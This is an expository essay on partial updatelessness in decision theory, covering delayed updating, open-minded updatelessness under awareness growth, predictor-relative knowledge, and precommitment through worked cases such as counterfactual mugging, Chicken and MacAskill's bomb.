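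The delay also limits how long the agent keeps paying, but not how much it pays in that time. If Omega asks in week 1 for a whole year's payments, $5,200 against a prize of $520,000, the agent pays in full. If Omega asks for the same amount in weekly instalments, the agent stops after paying $1,000. This will not satisfy anyone who objects to large sacrifices for branches that never happened. A bargain between branches would limit the total.

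### What a predictor can do with a known delay

Suppose Omega still asks for $100 a week for a year after tails, but now pays $520,000 on heads only if it predicts that the agent would have made all 52 payments. Under the prior, the policy of paying every week is worth $257,400, so the delayed agent starts paying, but it stops in week 11. Omega foresees this and pays nothing on heads, so the agent has an even chance of losing $1,000.

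The table gives the value by the prior of what each agent actually does over a year.

| Weekly game | Updating agent | Delay of ten weeks | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin, prize week by week | $0 | $49,500 | $257,400 |
| A fresh coin every week | $0 | $257,400 | $257,400 |
| One coin, prize only for all 52 payments | $0 | −$500 | $257,400 |

In the last row, the delayed agent does worse than both extremes because it evaluates a policy it will abandon. It could avoid the loss by considering only policies it expects to follow to the end. It would then refuse from the first week and get nothing, like the updating agent.

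An extortionist who knows the length of the delay can also wait it out. In Soares and Fallenstein's virus case, the virus costs the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. An agent with a ten-week delay would still be using beliefs from before the release at that deadline, so it would refuse to pay, and the researcher never releases the virus. But suppose the researcher writes a virus that does its damage after eleven weeks and accepts payment until then. By the eleventh week, K includes the release, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can foresee that the agent will pay, and therefore releases the virus.

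### Choosing the delay

These examples suggest that the delay should at least outlast any bargain or threat the agent is likely to face. A hitchhiker with a ten-week delay pays a driver who collects on arrival in the city. If he could only pay from his wages three months later, he would refuse when the time came, and the driver would foresee this and leave him in the desert. But with a longer delay, the agent also makes more payments on old coin flips and spends more time pleasing lizards.

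The delay can also vary. If f(t) is half of t, a fact learned in week n enters K in week 2n. If f(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, it enters in week 2^n. A fact learned in week 3 then enters in week 8, and one learned in week 10 enters in week 1,024, almost twenty years later. Such an agent soon updates on the first things it learns, perhaps including which planet it is on, but an extortionist would have to wait a very long time for it to update on later coin flips. However, if it doesn't learn until week 10 that there are no lizards, it will keep trying to please them until week 1,024.

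Demski had used a logarithm as an example in an earlier scheme, *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), where the delay is in computation. A reasoner uses its beliefs after f(n) steps of computing to choose a policy for acting on its beliefs after n steps, much like the limited early self that had one minute to think about a digit of pi. The length of the first stage involves the same trade-off. Demski calls the scheme "a dirty trick" and says that it gives no guidance about f. Its success also depends on the predictor. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the first stage has to be short enough for the predictor to work through it.

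Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, suggested in a comment on the post that the agent could decide at an even earlier stage how to use the early one. Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but give more control to a very early stage, when the agent knows little. He thinks no general method can find the right f, because the agent would already have to know which information it wants to use. He found the same circularity in choosing a program.

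A reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* came closer to a rule for particular facts. If you would have worked out the digit of pi after 1,000 days without Omega's visit, you would have refused an offer that first arrived on day 1,001. So perhaps you should stop paying on the day you would have found out anyway. This ties the delay to something other than the agent's preferences about the result. But it gives no delay for a coin that the agent would have seen land, so in that case an agent following the rule simply updates.

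## Revising the prior when new possibilities come to mind

An agent that judges policies by an old prior can weigh only the possibilities it had thought of when it formed that prior. The agent that was certain Omega's coins were fair lost $89.90 a game because nearly all of them landed tails. It may never have thought of biased coins.

An agent undergoes *awareness growth* when it thinks of a possibility that it had not considered before and so had assigned no probability. For example, a player might discover one of a board game's rules halfway through the game. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when this happens. Conditioning, the ordinary way of learning, doesn't help because it only rules out possibilities the agent already has in mind and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the simplest case, given in a comment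 on the paper, an agent has thought only of X and Y and is certain that one of them is true. It stays certain of that whatever it conditions on, so a third possibility Z that occurs to it later gets a probability of zero.

### Closed and open minds

A *closed-mindedly* updateless agent carries on with its policy as if the new possibility had never occurred to it. It never goes back on a plan, but it also can't correct for anything its prior left out. The plan may also turn out to be impossible, for instance if a newly discovered rule forbids the next move. Macé and colleagues think this second problem is minor, since the agent could follow the nearest policy it can carry out.

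An *open-mindedly* updateless agent builds a new prior. Call the moment whose standpoint it judges policies from time 0. Write P⁺ for the probabilities that, as it now sees things, it should have had at time 0 if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. The agent finds the policy π that maximises

Σ P⁺(o | π) · U(o)

among the policies that fit what it has already done, and from then on it does π(e). It repeats this whenever its awareness grows. It never conditions P⁺ on e, so it still ignores its ordinary evidence when it compares policies.

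This is enough to help the agent with the biased coins. Suppose it now thinks it should have assigned a 1% probability at time 0 to Omega's coins landing tails 999 times in 1,000. A policy can depend on the results of earlier tosses, and the best one is to pay at first but refuse once the first thirteen tosses have all landed tails. Under the new prior, paying on the next toss would then have an expected gain of 0.99 × 0.5¹³ × $4,950 = $0.60 from the possibility that the coins are fair, and an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.999¹³ × $89.90 = $0.89 from the possibility that they are biased. The closed-minded agent goes on paying after the same thirteen tails.

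A reader remarked that the idea fits well with Meacham's cohesive decision theory. One author agreed and suggested treating an agent's ur-priors as the ones it should have had if it had been more aware, so that the ur-priors would change whenever the agent thought of something new.

### A game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive on). In Macé and colleagues' version, Alice sees a predictor's move before she makes her own. The predictor foresees her policy perfectly and picks the best response. It swerves if she would dare even after seeing it dare, and it dares if she would swerve. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash.

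If Alice updates, she will swerve when she sees the predictor dare, because a payoff of −1 is better than −10. The predictor knows this, so it dares. If Alice is updateless, she adopts the policy of always daring, so the predictor swerves and she gets 0.

Alice might also face a "crazy" type of opponent, which dares regardless of Alice's policy. Such an opponent could still be rational, since it might like crashes or have wrongly predicted that Alice would swerve. Let p be the prior probability that Alice is facing this type.

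| Alice's policy | Against the normal predictor | Against the crazy type | Value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the opponent dares | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy when p exceeds 1/10. At p = 0.05, Alice adopts the policy of always daring, which is worth −0.5. If her opponent then dares, she can infer that it is the crazy type, because the normal predictor would have swerved, but she still drives on into the crash. This is the same kind of sacrifice as paying Omega after tails, but much larger.

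### An opponent Alice had not thought of

Suppose that Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She plans always to dare and expects every opponent to swerve. If her opponent does swerve, nothing new occurs to her. If it dares, she is looking at something that she thought could not happen, and Macé and colleagues assume that this makes her think of the crazy type. (They note that she might instead suspect that her eyes are deceiving her.)

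A closed-minded Alice still drives on. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given the crazy type at the start. If she thinks hypotheses she knows nothing about deserve equal probabilities, her answer is 1/2. Always daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues call equal probabilities unrealistic here and think it slightly more realistic for her to consider what sort of evolutionary process might have shaped her opponents. She would still swerve if that gave her any probability above 1/10.

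The normal predictor foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of the crazy type and swerve, so it dares. Alice gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. The predictor gains by making her consider the crazy type, even though it is not that type itself.

In Macé and colleagues' terms, Alice is *exploitable* through awareness growth. An agent is exploitable if, for some prior and some type of adversary, the adversary does best by making the agent aware of something, and the policies that then look best to the agent do worse against that adversary than the ones that looked best before.

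### Which loss to accept

Macé and colleagues define two versions of open-minded updatelessness. An *ex-ante optimal* agent always follows the available policy that is best according to its revised prior. An *unexploitable* agent does the same unless the revision would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

No policy in this game is both optimal and unexploitable if p is above 1/10. With either type of opponent, Alice can reach the point where the opponent has dared and she has thought of the crazy type. She cannot tell which type she is facing, so her policy must prescribe the same action for both. If that action is "swerve", the normal predictor dares and she loses 1 that she could have kept. If it is "dare", she crashes into the crazy type and loses 9 more than she had to. By the revised prior, swerving is better by 9p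 − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is 4 at p = 1/2. Swerving is therefore optimal when p is above 1/10, but the unexploitable policy is to dare.

Macé and colleagues prefer the first version. They argue that if Alice really thinks p should have been 1/2, she thinks the exploitable policy is best on average, and that refusing it just to deny one type of opponent a gain gives exploitation too much importance. In a reply to a reader, one of them adds that if Alice had known of both types from the start, she would have chosen the same policy and the normal predictor would have exploited her in the same way. On this view, her loss comes from the chance of meeting crazy drivers rather than from her open-mindedness.

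The reply did not satisfy a reader who had earlier written about agents racing to commit before their rivals. He argued that open-minded agents could race to behave in crazy ways to get that behavior into one another's priors. A threat would work on such an agent because the threat itself would be the new idea. The author answered that others would have an incentive to reveal only things the agent would have wanted to know at the start.

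This answer works for one idea at a time, but an adversary can choose which ideas to reveal. Suppose a third, generous type of opponent always dares but gives a payoff of 10 to anyone who also dares. If the three types are equally likely, always daring is worth (0 − 10 + 10)/3 = 0 and swerving is still worth −1. A normal predictor who wants Alice to swerve will make her think of the crazy type and not mention the generous one. According to the prior over all three types, she would have done better to think of neither the crazy type nor the generous one.

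Macé and colleagues developed the scheme with AI systems in mind. They worry that an early system, under pressure to commit first, might fix a bargaining policy before it has thought of possibilities such as the notions of fairness that other parties might hold. This could be catastrophic. An open-minded system could commit early and still correct the policy when it thought of such a possibility, provided it had not yet done anything irreversible.

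The agent might not stay open-minded, however. Macé and colleagues think it could want to close its mind if open-mindedness takes too much computation, or if it expects to be led to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. Another possible reason is that others respond better to a closed mind, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment. This happens in the game of Chicken. If Alice suspects that someone might talk her into swerving, she has a reason to bind herself beforehand, but she will then crash into any crazy driver she failed to imagine.

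### What probability a new idea should get

Alice's decision depends on whether p is above 1/10, and Macé and colleagues leave open how to set it. Assigning equal probabilities to the hypotheses doesn't work as a general method, because the result depends on how finely one divides them. If Alice distinguished ten kinds of normal predictor, the crazy type would get a probability of 1/11 and she would drive on.

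The best-known proposal is *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø introduced. It requires an agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the agent had already thought of, then

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate the rule with a cinema that shows one foreign film a night. You think a German film is twice as likely as a French one, and you have considered only thrillers and comedies. Then it occurs to you that the film could be a drama. Under the rule, German should remain twice as likely as French, which sounds sensible. But the rule doesn't determine how likely a drama is. It also doesn't help Alice, who had only one hypothesis about her opponent and so has no ratio to keep.

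Steele and Stefánsson argue that the rule is also wrong in general, because a new idea can favour one old possibility over another. In one of their examples, you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late. You become convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Another friend then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. It isn't irrational to now think an affair less likely, relative to warm friendship, than you did before.

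The rule fails in the same way when a new idea only divides the old possibilities more finely. Suppose you realise that the film's language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. A thriller therefore becomes more likely relative to a comedy. A defender could say that you should have drawn this conclusion before. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you had most of what you needed for the inference but couldn't make it without the new idea. Another defence is that you first become aware of the new possibilities without changing the ratios, and then change the ratios through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing happens at the second step for you to learn from.

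Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020) gives a pair of cases that make the rule hard to repair. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each, so the probability that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. If the probability that the landlord is singing keeps its ratio both to the probability that Bob is and to the probability that some tenant is, the other tenant gets a probability of zero. The natural change is to keep the landlord and Bob equal and lower both, say to 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for the other tenant.

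In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You assign probability 0.5 to each of heads and the lion. You then realise that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads should stay at 0.5, and Stonehenge's probability should come entirely from the lion's. The two cases are formally identical, with heads corresponding to the landlord and the lion to Bob, but they call for opposite changes. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule is likely to give the right answer in both.

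This kind of mistake can change what an updateless agent does. Suppose Omega plays its usual game with such a coin but offers a prize of only $150. If heads has probability 1/2, a policy of paying is worth $75 − $50 = $25. An agent that keeps heads and lion equally likely and gives each of the three pictures probability 1/3 values the policy at $50 − $66.67 = −$16.67. It refuses to pay only because it has heard of another design.

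Mahtani explains this by saying that you had attitudes to the unconsidered possibilities all along. These attitudes are reflected in how surprised you would have been to meet another tenant, and they determine how your probabilities should change. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to her cases by separating two stages. An agent first revises what it takes the possibilities to be, then extends its beliefs to them, and a rule like reverse Bayesianism applies to the second stage. Schipper (2025) shows in a preliminary note that an agent with slightly less than full confidence in its prior may appear to break reverse Bayesianism, because a new idea can lead it to switch to a different prior.

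Alice could also prepare for surprises by reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that everything she has thought of is wrong. Macé and colleagues agree that she should, but the catch-all doesn't determine what she should do once she has a specific new hypothesis. Many philosophers regard catch-alls as defective. De Canson disagrees in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, arguing that orthodox Bayesianism can treat awareness growth as a refinement of the possibilities one already had. The difference could affect what Alice does. If she reserved 5% and the crazy type's probability must come from that 5%, p is at most 0.05 and she drives on, whereas p can be 1/2 if she may set the prior afresh.

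### New idea or new evidence?

An open-minded agent takes in new ideas and ignores new evidence, so it has to be able to tell them apart. This is easy in Nesov's story, where Omega's visit makes the agent think of the game for the first time and the result of the toss is ordinary evidence. The agent adds Omega and the terms of the game to its prior, keeps the probability of heads at one half, and pays. This justifies Nesov's own calculation, which uses knowledge of the game but not of the toss. But once someone mentions the being that rewards people for refusing Omega, the agent must add that being to its prior too, and may then refuse to pay.

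Alice's situation is less clear, because the same event gives her both the idea of the crazy type and strong evidence for it. She is supposed to keep the idea and set aside the evidence. Suppose that on calm reflection she would have given the crazy type 2% at the start. Always daring is worth −0.2 at that probability, so she ought to drive on, even though a normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved. Few people would keep their estimate from rising above 10% while watching a car come straight at them. Mahtani describes a milder mixture, in which something in the singer's tone both makes you think of the possibility of another tenant and makes that possibility more likely. She argues that ordinary conditioning explains the whole change if you had a suitable attitude to that possibility all along.

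Soto, who mapped the degrees of partial updatelessness, points out that an agent updates more if it counts more things as awareness growth. In his example of a mugging over a digit of pi, this classification can determine whether the agent pays. Suppose the agent thinks of a method for computing the digit for the first time, uses it, and finds that it has lost. If the agent counts the result as evidence, it ignores the result and pays. If it counts the result as part of the new idea, it decides that it should have known the digit at time 0, and refuses. *Open-minded updatelessness* faces a related difficulty, as one of its authors admits, when an agent thinks of a mathematical claim and learns its proof at the same moment. Nobody knows what probability the agent should have given the claim beforehand, though the same author regards this as a problem for every theory that needs such probabilities.

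Demski uses "open-minded" more broadly. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, he imagines that the builders of an AI know exactly what people value but have narrowed the human prior to two candidates. Giving both equal weight would lead to a catastrophe as judged by one of them, and the AI will be able to find out which is right. The AI should clearly update on what it finds. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior to endorse.

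An agent like this can revise its prior without thinking of any new possibility. Macé and colleagues would also like agents to reconsider their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors. But an agent that is allowed to revise its prior for any reason could learn that a coin landed tails and conclude that it should have expected tails. It would then behave like an ordinary updating agent. To avoid this, it has to distinguish an unreasonable prior from a reasonable one that gave a low probability to what happened. Neither proposal includes a test for that.

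## Judging policies by what the predictor knew

An agent that revises its own prior must judge for itself which facts to take in. It could instead base that choice on what another party knew. Most of the puzzle cases involve a party that predicts the agent or responds to it, and what that party knew at the time doesn't depend on which facts the agent would like to leave out.

The reason for this proposal is that an agent's policy can affect a predictor only through what the predictor could foresee. If the predictor already knew some fact when it made its prediction, it had no apparent need to consider what the agent would do if the fact were false, so the agent seems to lose nothing by updating on it. If the predictor didn't know the fact, its prediction had to allow for both possibilities, and the agent should judge its policy without updating on the fact.

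### The rule and the boxes

Nobody seems to have stated the rule in full. Parts of it appear in online discussions, where people have suggested that an agent should be updateless enough to coordinate with the parties that matter, but updated enough to decide before it runs out of time or memory. In one version, the agent should reason from what is common knowledge among it and the other parties about one another. Each party can derive recommendations from this shared knowledge and follow them as if they came from an adjudicator. Different groups of parties will share different amounts of knowledge. The exact statement that follows is a reconstruction from such remarks.

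Let K be what the agent and the other party both knew when that party predicted or responded to the agent. Under the general rule for partial updatelessness, the agent picks the policy π with the highest EU(π | K) and takes the action π(e). The probability is again interpreted evidentially.

"What both knew" must also be common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Otherwise the agent may be unable to tell what K contains. One can get such a K by sorting the possible situations into the smallest groups for which the agent and the other party can each always tell which group they are in.

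In Newcomb's problem, the agent has no evidence about the opaque box's contents to ignore, so it takes one box. With transparent boxes, the agent sees the million, but it ignores this and again takes one box, because the predictor couldn't have known that the box would be full before deciding whether to fill it. In the hitchhiker case, the agent ignores the fact that it has reached the city, because the driver didn't know in the desert that it would, and so it pays her.

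### The bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill describes a much harsher case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right one is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent. She put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and nothing otherwise. She made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note explaining that she predicted "right" and so planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

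CDT and EDT agents pay $100 and live. An agent that judges policies by what the predictor knew ignores the bomb and the note, since they came after the prediction. Suppose again that death counts as a loss of $1,000,000. If the agent's policy is to take the left box even with a bomb in it, the predictor almost always foresees this and plants no bomb, so the expected loss is a tiny fraction of a cent. A policy of taking the right box on seeing a bomb costs almost exactly $100. The agent therefore takes the box with the bomb in it, as functional decision theory also recommends. It would pay the $100 only if the predictor's error rate were above about one in ten thousand, or if death counted as a loss of more than about 10²⁶ dollars.

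These figures assume that the simulated agent sees a bomb. MacAskill doesn't specify what it sees, and one of his readers noticed that the answer depends on it. If the simulation sees an empty left box, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right one when the left contains a bomb. The predictor then foresees "left" and plants no bomb, and if she errs, which is rare, the agent loses only $100. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by stipulating that Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Judging a policy therefore requires knowing which situation the prediction was about, as well as what the predictor knew.

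MacAskill thinks that taking the bomb violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a basic constraint on any decision theory that requires an agent who is certain of each act's outcome to choose the act with the best one. Abram Demski replied that agents who would take the left box almost never find a bomb there, and that objecting to the rare exception is like complaining about a bet at excellent odds after losing it. He adds that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, which supplies the probabilities for judging their policies. In the bomb case, that account would start before the prediction, and judging policies by what the predictor knew starts at the same point. But the agent in front of the boxes can still pay $100 and live, while a gambler who has lost can't take the bet back. The comparison shows that the policy was good to have, which MacAskill could accept.

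If the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb, an agent who sees one may be the simulation. A reader pointed out that someone who cares only about their own survival should then take the right box, since a simulation ends whatever it chooses, while a real person who took the left box would burn. Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". Another reader objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left box before opening their eyes. The two eventually agreed that someone who had failed to commit could rationally take the right box.

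Even if the agent cares about what happens to the real agent, its choice depends on which box it expects to take. If it expects to take the right box, it knows that both the real agent and the copy see a bomb, so it is equally likely to be either. If it is the copy, taking the left box would save the real agent $100, but if it is real, taking the left box would kill it, so it takes the right box. If it expects to take the left box, it knows that the real agent would almost never see a bomb. Since it sees one, it is almost certainly the copy, so it takes the left box.

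*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the bomb to ransomware. An extortionist who loses money when a company refuses to pay will encrypt data only at companies they expect to pay. A company that always refuses is usually left alone, but occasionally an extortionist misjudges it and the company loses its data. This makes a policy of refusing easier to accept. But ransomware differs from the bomb in two ways. Most companies will face other extortionists, who may hear that they refused, and losing data is less bad than dying. MacAskill excluded the first difference by making his agent the last person alive.

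### What Omega knew about the coin

The rule gives two answers in counterfactual mugging because Omega learns how the coin landed only after setting the terms. Based on what Omega knows when it sets them, the agent should pay. By the time Omega asks for the money, both it and the agent know that the coin landed tails. If K includes that result, the agent refuses.

We can't choose between these answers by looking at when Omega makes its prediction. On tails, Omega doesn't need to predict anything. On heads, it already knows how the coin landed when it predicts, and it considers what the agent would have done on tails, a situation it knows didn't arise. The agent's policy for tails therefore affects Omega even though Omega knows the result, so the motive for the rule fails.

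*Pragmatic FDT* calls a predictor "counterfactual" if it considers what the agent would do in a scenario that may not be real, and it puts the transparent boxes, the hitchhiker and the mugging in the same class. But the hitchhiker and the mugging differ in what the predictor knows. When the driver predicts whether her passenger would pay in the city, she doesn't yet know whether he will get there. In the mugging, if the coin lands heads, Omega already knows that the situation it is considering never happened.

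The natural fix is to take K from the time when the other party settled how it would respond to each possible prediction. *Pragmatic FDT* offers some support for this, since it treats a counterfactual predictor as another player in a game, and a player can have a strategy before learning how chance events turn out. Nesov's Omega settled its strategy before the toss, so the agent pays. If a stranger invents the game only after seeing tails, he never planned to pay a prize on heads. The agent should then take the result into account and refuse, which seems right.

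The repair also changes the verdict in the game with the silver coin, where Omega saw the coin before making its prediction. If Omega settled the terms before looking at the coin, the agent should pay in that game too, and so gain an expected $100 under the prior.

### When the prior gives the same answer

With this repair, the rule often agrees with full updatelessness. Suppose the other party considered only situations that it still thought possible when it settled on its strategy. Then every situation that affects its response belongs to the same group as the actual one, so its response doesn't link branches where K is true to branches where K is false. Its response also can't have caused anything it already knew. If nobody else links the branches, updating on K is therefore harmless by the test for linked branches, and the agent does what an updateless agent would do.

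The lizards in Demski's Lizard World do link them, and an updateless agent may refuse to pay Omega because of the lizards. But Omega knew that it was on Earth when it settled the game, and the agent knows this too. An agent that keeps this fact can ignore the lizards, so it pays. Similarly, the demon who sets Newcomb's original problem knows that the problem isn't Schwarz's Revenge, so the agent can keep that fact too.

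In both examples, the updateless agent gives weight to something that the predictor already knew was false. The rule ignores it, which is a loss when judged by the prior, but most people would probably count that as an advantage. It is harder to explain why the rule shouldn't also consider what the lizards knew, since they too foresee the agent's behaviour and respond to it. The agent can say that it deals with Omega and not with lizards, but after tails, the prize for paying Omega is no more real than the lizards' prize. To exclude the lizards, the rule must count only parties that the agent actually faces, while still letting the agent value what those parties would have done in branches that were open when they settled their strategies. The rule could draw the line there, but the motive for the rule doesn't require it.

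### What a weaker predictor can track

Predictors also differ in how much they can foresee about the agent itself. In one online exchange, Omega has a little sister called Omicron, who can't tell what the agent would draw if it had a pen but can easily tell whether it will take one box. She only needs to model the small part of the agent's reasoning that deals with the choice. She doesn't need to know that the agent can feel the wind on its face if the wind doesn't affect its choice.

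Whether the agent includes such details in K matters if it lets them affect its choice. Suppose the agent rolls a die in private before choosing. Omicron knows how the agent would act on each roll, but not the result, and she fills the opaque box if she thinks the agent is more likely than not to take only that box. An agent that leaves the roll out of K can plan to take both boxes on a five or six and one box otherwise. Omicron then fills the box, and the policy is worth $1,000,000 + $1,000/3, or about $1,000,333.

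An agent that keeps its knowledge of the roll does much worse. Whatever it rolls, the policy that looks best is to take both boxes on that roll and one box on the other five, which seems to be worth $1,001,000. The agent therefore takes both boxes on every roll. Omicron foresees this, and the agent gets $1,000. Here the rule works well for the reason that motivates it.

A predictor can also be fairly accurate without tracking the agent's policy. MacAskill imagines a predictor who relies on nationality because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. *Pragmatic FDT* recommends taking both boxes here, because no policy can change where the agent comes from. It usually recommends both against a perceptive human too, since the agent would want both unless the person could tell that it was going to take one. It recommends one box against a predictor who simulates the agent,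 but if the agent can tell whether it is in the simulation, the best policy is to take one box there and both in reality.

Omicron's abilities could be limited in a similar way. Suppose she can work out what each decision theory recommends but can't tell which theory the agent will adopt. An agent who is still choosing a theory then has no reason to adopt one that recommends taking only one box from her. The chance that she has filled that box doesn't depend on which theory the agent adopts, so taking only that box means giving up $1,000.

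### One act foreseen by two parties

Suppose Omega settles the usual game before tossing the coin, and the coin lands tails. A banker sees the result and, before Omega asks for the $100, predicts whether the agent will pay. If she predicts a refusal, she puts $6,000 in the agent's account. If the coin had landed heads, she would have done nothing. Neither she nor Omega ever makes a mistake, and the agent knows all this but hasn't yet looked at its account.

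The agent could treat the predictors before and after a commitment date differently because they had separate boxes, but here it has to respond to Omega and the banker with the same act.

| Standpoint | Paying | Refusing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Omega knew | $4,950 | $3,000 | pay |
| What the banker knew | −$100 | $6,000 | refuse |
| Each party's reward judged by its own knowledge, then added | $4,900 | $6,000 | refuse |

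In the first row, the banker's $6,000 counts for half because she pays it only on tails. In the last row, the agent counts a 50% chance of Omega's $10,000, the banker's full $6,000, and its own full $100 payment, since it knows it would have to pay.

The rule as stated refers to only one other party, so it can't choose between these verdicts. The best extension is probably to keep only what is common knowledge among the agent and all the parties. In this example, the agent then judges by what Omega knew, and pays. This calculation includes both rewards at their probabilities before the toss. Judging by the banker's knowledge leaves out Omega's prize, although the agent's policy affects it.

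But adding parties can only shrink K. Suppose a being settled its strategy at the beginning of the universe, when it knew almost nothing, and will pay the agent one cent for some act today. If the agent may keep only what this being knew, it has to leave out nearly everything it has learned. The cent will hardly affect the calculation, but the agent will have to include the lizards again.

Adding up the rewards separately would limit each party's influence to what it has to offer. But the total isn't an expected value under any single set of probabilities, because it gives heads a probability of one half when counting the prize and zero when counting the cost. In the example, this method leads the agent to refuse, which is $1,950 worse than paying when judged before the toss.

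### Not knowing what the predictor knew

An agent often has to guess what the other party knew, just as Alice had to guess which type of opponent she faced in Chicken. Suppose a stranger offers Nesov's game after a coin has landed tails. The agent thinks there is a 1.5% chance that the stranger decided to offer the game before the toss and would have paid the prize on heads. Otherwise, he thought it up after seeing tails and would have done nothing on heads.

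The agent could work out the value of paying for each possibility and average the results. Paying is worth $4,950 if the stranger settled the game before the toss and −$100 if he settled it afterwards, so the average is

0.015 × $4,950 − 0.985 × $100 = −$24.25,

and the agent refuses. But this average counts the $100 loss as certain in one case and as only half likely in the other. The agent could instead leave out the result of the toss, because it isn't sure that the stranger didn't know it when he settled the game. Paying is then worth

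0.015 × $4,950 − 0.985 × $50 = $25,

and the agent pays.

The second method treats the stranger's knowledge as one more uncertain fact, and it gives the same answer as judging policies by the prior. Requiring K to be common knowledge also gives that answer. The agent can't know that the stranger settled his strategy after seeing tails, so the result can't be common knowledge between them at that point. Under this requirement, the less an agent knows about a predictor, the less of its own knowledge it can use to judge its policies. With a complete stranger, it may have to judge them almost as an updateless agent would.

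The agent may also be unsure how well the predictor knows it. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) studies a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega has all of Alice's data and perhaps more. The best choice depends heavily on how strongly Alice believes that Omega knows more than she does about the system that makes her decisions. If she doesn't believe this at all, only taking both boxes is optimal by the paper's standard.

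In a simple model, she needs only a slight belief that Omega can predict her for taking one box to be the better choice. Let h be her probability that Omega knows enough to predict her perfectly, and suppose that its prediction is otherwise unrelated to what she does. Taking one box then gains her an expected h × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so it is better whenever h is above one in a thousand.

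## Ordinary updating with a few chosen precommitments

The schemes described so far change how an agent compares policies in every situation. A more practical agent could update on everything it learns and make exceptions only where it expects to gain from them. Each exception is a *precommitment*, in which the agent binds itself, or makes a resolution it treats as binding, for a particular kind of situation. A traveller might resolve to pay any driver who rescues him, and still decide everything else based on the evidence he has.

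Many people already think about predictors this way. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of those who wanted to take one box were following EDT. They argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there, and many agreed that this also supports taking one box when both are transparent. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that someone who can commit before the prediction should do so, but people disagree about what to do without such a commitment.

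### What a precommitment needs

To prepare for counterfactual mugging, an updating agent has to commit to paying before Omega makes its prediction. Omega has to be able to detect or foresee the commitment, and the agent has to keep it if the coin lands tails.

The first condition depends more on what the other party learns, and when, than on when the commitment is made. In Chicken, a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees this while he can still swerve. If he doesn't see it and throws out his own wheel, they crash, even if she threw hers out first.

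Detection can be very imperfect. Say that Omega predicts payment with probability d if the agent has committed and f if it hasn't. Committing is then worth

0.5 × (d − f) × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100,

which is positive if the commitment raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. Keeping the commitment is harder, because the agent has to pay at a moment when it can see that paying gains it nothing. If Omega foresees that the agent will give in, the agent has gained nothing by committing.

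### When most of the people who ask are frauds

Most strangers who ask for $100 because of a coin toss are not Omega. Suppose that a fraction r of the strangers the agent might meet are genuine and play Nesov's game. The rest are frauds, who always ask for $100 and never pay anyone. The agent can't tell them apart. A commitment to pay gains $4,950 on average from a genuine stranger and loses $100 to a fraud, so it is worth making if

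4,950r > 100(1 − r).

This holds when r, the share of strangers who are genuine, is above 100/5,050, or about 2%. At 5% the agent gains $152.50 per stranger, and at 1% it loses $49.50. The share of requests that are genuine is lower than r, because genuine strangers ask only when the coin lands tails. At the break-even point it is about 1%.

An agent that chooses its commitments one by one can also make them narrower. Suppose it commits to paying only strangers with good references. All genuine strangers have them, and a tenth of frauds can forge them. The average loss per fraud then falls to $10, and r needs to be only about 0.2%.

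However, the commitment may change r. If Omega can detect the commitment, frauds may be able to as well, and they will seek out people who have made it. If strangers have no references, the gain from one genuine stranger covers the losses to at most 49 frauds. The agent would therefore be wise to include a clause that ends the commitment if evidence of fraud builds up. The clause must not release the agent merely because a coin landed tails.

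### Learning a fact without responding to it

Soto argues that agents face a trade-off between the value of learning and the strategic value of not responding to what they learn. For example, if Alice updates on the other driver's action in Chicken, she never crashes, but he gains some control over what she does.

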